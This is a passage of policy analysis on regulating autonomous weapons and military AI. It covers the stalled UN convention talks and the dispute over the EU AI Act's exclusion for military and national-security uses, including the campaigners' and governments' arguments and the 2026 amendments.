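The convention's recent record is poor, however. Its parties last adopted a new protocol in 2003, and their annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Belgium warned in October 2026 that confidence in the convention would weaken significantly if the parties failed to adopt a treaty mandate, and they then failed to adopt one. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process, like those that produced the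 landmine treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

Stop Killer Robots would accept either route. In *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025), it argued that a binding instrument matters more than the forum. Its August 2026 briefing also suggests using Article 8 of the convention. Under that article, a majority of the parties, currently 65, can have the UN convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Seventy parties have endorsed negotiations on the rolling text, but some may not want to negotiate without the major powers. Russia and the United States could also attend such a conference and insist on consensus. The idea has nevertheless spread beyond the campaign. Panama's delegate said in September that a joint paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore mentioned Article 8 as an option.

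EU governments could join a treaty made outside the CCW without a common position, as they did with the landmine treaty, which Austria helped to draft in 1997 and Finland did not join until 2012. France and Germany would face a harder choice, because they might have to decide between a binding treaty without Russia and the United States or a weaker text with them. France, at least, is willing to work towards any mandate that can win consensus, which suggests that it would rather keep both countries in the talks.

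## The dispute over the AI Act's military and national-security exclusion

EU governments prefer to discuss autonomous weapons at the UN, and they secured an exclusion for military and national-security AI in Article 2(3) of the AI Act. The 2024 Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, including testing, documentation and human oversight. Stop Killer Robots opposed a blanket exemption in a 2023 joint article, but other organisations drafted the detailed amendments.

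### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 exempted only AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year, Slovenia, which then held the Council's presidency, drafted a compromise that added national security to the exemption. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a legal organisation in The Hague, quotes both versions in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*.

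By the end of 2022 the governments had agreed on their full negotiating position, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). They added defence to the exemption, extended it to private contractors and dropped the word "exclusively". Agence Europe attributed the exemptions to "the will of a number of Member States".

| Date | Text | AI outside the Act |
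|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Developed or used exclusively for military purposes |
| Late 2021 | Slovenian presidency's compromise | Developed or used exclusively for military or national-security purposes |
| December 2022 | Council's general approach | Any AI, in so far as it serves military, defence or national-security activities, whoever carries them out |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Same as the Commission proposal |
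| June 2024 | Final Act | Any AI, in so far as it serves exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever carries out the activity |

Despite its calls for a ban on autonomous weapons, Parliament accepted the Commission's military exclusion and never tried to bring weapons under the Act. It disagreed with the Council mainly about national security. The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 gave the governments most of what they wanted, but restored the word "exclusively" to the exclusion. The recital that explains the exclusion still lacks that word, probably because the negotiators took the passage from the Council's draft.

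### What the final wording covers

The exclusion in Article 2(3) depends on the purpose of each sale or use, so the Act can cover the same software for one customer and not for another. According to *Recital 24*, the official explanation reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that sells an image-analysis program to both an army and a police force must make the program comply with the Act. The army can still use its copy without following the Act. An army can also use a purely civilian product outside the Act, whether or not it modifies the product.

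The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor that runs surveillance software for an intelligence service is exempt, just like the service. ECNL had complained that the 2021 compromise left it unclear whether the Act would cover systems that companies developed on their own initiative to sell to armies. The final wording exempts those systems.

Under the recital, the Act also applies when someone uses a military system, even temporarily, for humanitarian work, policing or another civilian purpose. That user must make sure the system complies. The Slovenian text of 2021 already contained a version of this safeguard, which ECNL called a good starting point, so campaigners cannot take credit for it.

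### The campaigners' case

Catherine Connolly, who managed Automated Decision Research for the campaign, wrote the 2023 article with Francesca Fanucci of ECNL, which published it first. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, promoted it that September in *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), about ten weeks before the final deal.

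In *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, Fanucci and Connolly opposed a blanket exemption for military, defence or national-security AI and called for risk and impact assessments before a system's deployment and throughout its use. They accepted that each government could still make its own rules, but argued that separate national rules would not work well because defence policies are interconnected and affect people beyond a country's borders.

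Much of the article is about AI outside weapons. For example, a defence ministry might use software to sort job applications, and the software might favour men or applicants from a particular ethnic group. Fanucci and Connolly asked why this software should be exempt from the checks it would face at a private company. This is their best example, since sorting CVs rarely involves military secrets and the laws of war do not cover it.

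They also cited Pegasus, phone-hacking software that the Israeli company NSO Group sold for security purposes and that governments used against journalists, lawyers and political opponents. Pegasus is good evidence that officials abuse the label of national security, but weaker evidence against the AI Act's exclusion, because it is mainly a hacking tool and the Act might not have covered it anyway.

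At the end of the article, ECNL asks readers to urge their governments and members of parliament to oppose blanket exemptions in the AI Act, while Stop Killer Robots asks them to sign a petition for new international law on autonomous weapons. Although the campaign's researcher helped argue for changing the Act, the campaign used its own call to action for the treaty.

ECNL drafted the wider civil-society amendments before the Council settled its position. Stop Killer Robots was not among the seven organisations that endorsed them: EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ARTICLE 19, Electronic Frontier Finland, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Panoptykon Foundation.

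ECNL's amendments were also more modest than the article. They would have kept an exclusion for "operations having military or defence implications" under the EU's common foreign and security policy. ECNL wanted governments to justify each national-security exemption as strictly necessary and proportionate. With these changes, the Act would probably have covered an army's recruitment software but not its targeting software in an EU military mission.

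ECNL's amendment was also flawed. Read literally, it might have exempted EU missions while applying the Act to military operations that member states conducted on their own. ECNL probably did not intend this, since its accompanying recital also mentioned national defence policies, but government lawyers would have had good reason to object.

### The governments' reasons

The recital justifies the exclusion with Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. It adds that international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI, and that national-security work has its own "operational needs", presumably including secrecy.

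National responsibility for security is a strong reason to exempt a state's own soldiers and intelligence officers from EU rules, but a weaker reason to exempt the products that companies sell them. The AI Act, officially *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is based on the EU's powers over data protection and the internal market. ECNL argued that basic requirements for products in that market would leave governments free to decide their own security policies.

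ECNL also relied on a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and others had challenged rules that made telecoms companies keep customer data. The Court held that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security.

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou reads the judgment as limiting the exception to purely governmental activity. On that reading, Article 2(3) arguably conflicts with EU law where it exempts private contractors. In 2021, months after the judgment, governments had tried to put nearly the same wording into a proposed privacy law that was never adopted.

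A reasonable objection to Vogiatzoglou is that the Court was deciding the scope of an existing law, and its judgment does not clearly oblige Parliament and the Council to extend a new law to every contractor. Only another case could settle this. But the judgment undermines the claim that Article 4(2) left the EU no choice. The governments could have accepted some common rules for suppliers and decided not to.

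The boundary of national security is also hard to apply. The Court's definition covers activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Ordinary crime, even when serious, falls under public security, where the AI Act applies. A developer often cannot know in advance which kind of case a tool will be used for. ECNL pointed out that nobody will build one system to investigate a bomb threat and another for a drug gang.

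Vogiatzoglou draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same difficulty, arguing that most suppliers will also want to sell to the police, so products solely for national security might not be profitable and the exception might matter little in practice. That is plausible for facial recognition or document-search software, but much less so for targeting software, which has few civilian buyers. Even when a supplier's product complies, the Act does not govern how an army or intelligence service uses it.

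International law suits weapons better than the AI Act does, because the laws of war govern whom soldiers may attack and how much harm to civilians is acceptable, while the Act mostly sets requirements for accuracy, security and record-keeping. Still, both could apply together, just as a military truck can be subject to both safety standards and the laws of war. The governments' argument also doesn't address domestic surveillance and army recruitment, where the laws of war are no substitute for the Act.

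The need for secrecy is a real problem, since documents about a targeting system could help an enemy deceive it. But the Act already lets the police register sensitive systems in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public, and an army could likewise assess a system in secret. It is harder to decide who would check the assessment. If only the army did, it could approve its own systems, much as governments now review their own weapons. Governments would have to trust outside inspectors with military secrets. Fanucci and Connolly do not say in their article which option they would choose.

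### A facial-recognition tool in three settings

The AI Act does not apply to a facial-recognition tool that a private company builds for an army to spot known enemy fighters near a base abroad, even if the company also operates the tool for the army.

The border police then get a copy and use it to compare travellers' faces with a list of wanted criminals. This is law enforcement, so the Act covers the tool. The Act lists identifying people at a distance by their faces as a high-risk use, and the recital makes the police responsible for the tool's compliance. They would also have to respect the Act's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, which has exceptions and has applied since February 2025.

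Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the high-risk requirements do not apply to this kind of tool until 2 December 2027. If the police had a copy before then and nobody significantly changed its design, the deadline would be 2 August 2030. The government might also claim that the police were looking for foreign saboteurs and that the Act did not apply. Vogiatzoglou mentions border management as an area where critics fear such claims.

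Finally, the developer sells the tool to a shopping-centre operator that wants to recognise shoplifters. This sale is plainly civilian, so the developer must meet the high-risk requirements and the buyer has its own duties. EU data protection law also strictly limits what a private company may do with people's faces. The army can keep using its original copy outside the Act.

The 2026 amendments may leave a gap when military tools move to civilian use. A company can keep selling an unchanged high-risk model without new obligations if it lawfully sold or supplied the first unit before the requirements took effect. The amendments do not specify whether a unit sold to an army counts as the first. If it does, an old military tool could reach private customers with fewer checks than a new civilian one.

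The campaigners' wording would have made the most difference to the army and the border police. Fanucci and Connolly would have required assessments before and during the army's use of the tool. ECNL's amendment would still have exempted the army if the base was part of an EU military operation. At the border, however, the government would have had to show that the exemption was necessary and proportionate, and mentioning saboteurs would not have been enough. Every version of the Act would have covered the sale to the shopping centres.

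### Why a narrower exclusion would not have banned autonomous weapons

Removing the military exclusion in Article 2(3) would not have made autonomous weapons illegal, because they are not on the Act's list of banned uses. A drone that targeted trucks is not on the list of high-risk uses either, so its maker would have had few new duties. A drone that used facial recognition to target particular people might have counted as a high-risk biometric system, but its maker could still have sold it after testing and documenting it.

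The Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems. This falls short of meaningful human control over each use of force, since a developer could meet the requirement with a good control panel and clear instructions. To ban autonomous weapons through the Act, Parliament and the Council would have had to add a new prohibition, which member governments would almost certainly have rejected. Even if it had passed, it would not have bound Russia or the United States, so the campaign would still have wanted a treaty.

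The Act could have done more about software that recommends targets or helps officers plan attacks. An assessment might show, for example, that a program often mistakes farmers for fighters. Stop Killer Robots has since widened its work to include such systems, so it has a stronger interest in the exclusion now than in 2023.

### The parallel exemption in the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, negotiated a convention on AI at the same time. Fanucci and Connolly feared that both the convention and the AI Act would leave out military and security uses, and both did. States that join the convention need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence.

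Vogiatzoglou finds the AI convention's national-security exemption particularly hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's best-known treaty, does not exclude national security. The AI convention refers to states' existing human-rights obligations, and people can still sue a government that violates them, but usually only after the harm has occurred. Someone under secret surveillance may never find out. Assessments before deployment would identify some of these problems earlier.

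In the Council of Europe's *AI in conflict* (2026), published on 13 November, the organisation's human rights commissioner, Michael O'Flaherty, warned of an automated "factory of targets" and called for disarming AI. The commissioner can put pressure on governments but cannot change the convention.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify it and delay some of its requirements. The changes to Article 2 concern AI in regulated products and the Act's relationship to data protection law, and they leave the military and national-security exclusion as it was. Parliament and the Council did extend the Act's list of prohibitions, adding AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

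A news search found no lobbying by Stop Killer Robots on these amendments, but the public record is incomplete, so there may have been some. Such lobbying would have been difficult anyway, because the Commission had proposed the amendments to reduce the burden on companies, and a demand for new military assessments would have conflicted with that aim.

On 28 September 2026, the European Parliament's external policies department published a study of the risks that military AI poses to human control, accountability and human rights. The study proposes stronger oversight at EU level (Πιτσιλλούδης, *Κινδύνους για τα ανθρώπινα δικαιώματα από τη χρήση ΤΝ σε στρατιωτικά συστήματα*, Cyprus News Agency, 2026). It does not bind the Commission or national governments, but MEPs could use it to ask for separate rules on military AI without reopening Article 2(3) of the AI Act.
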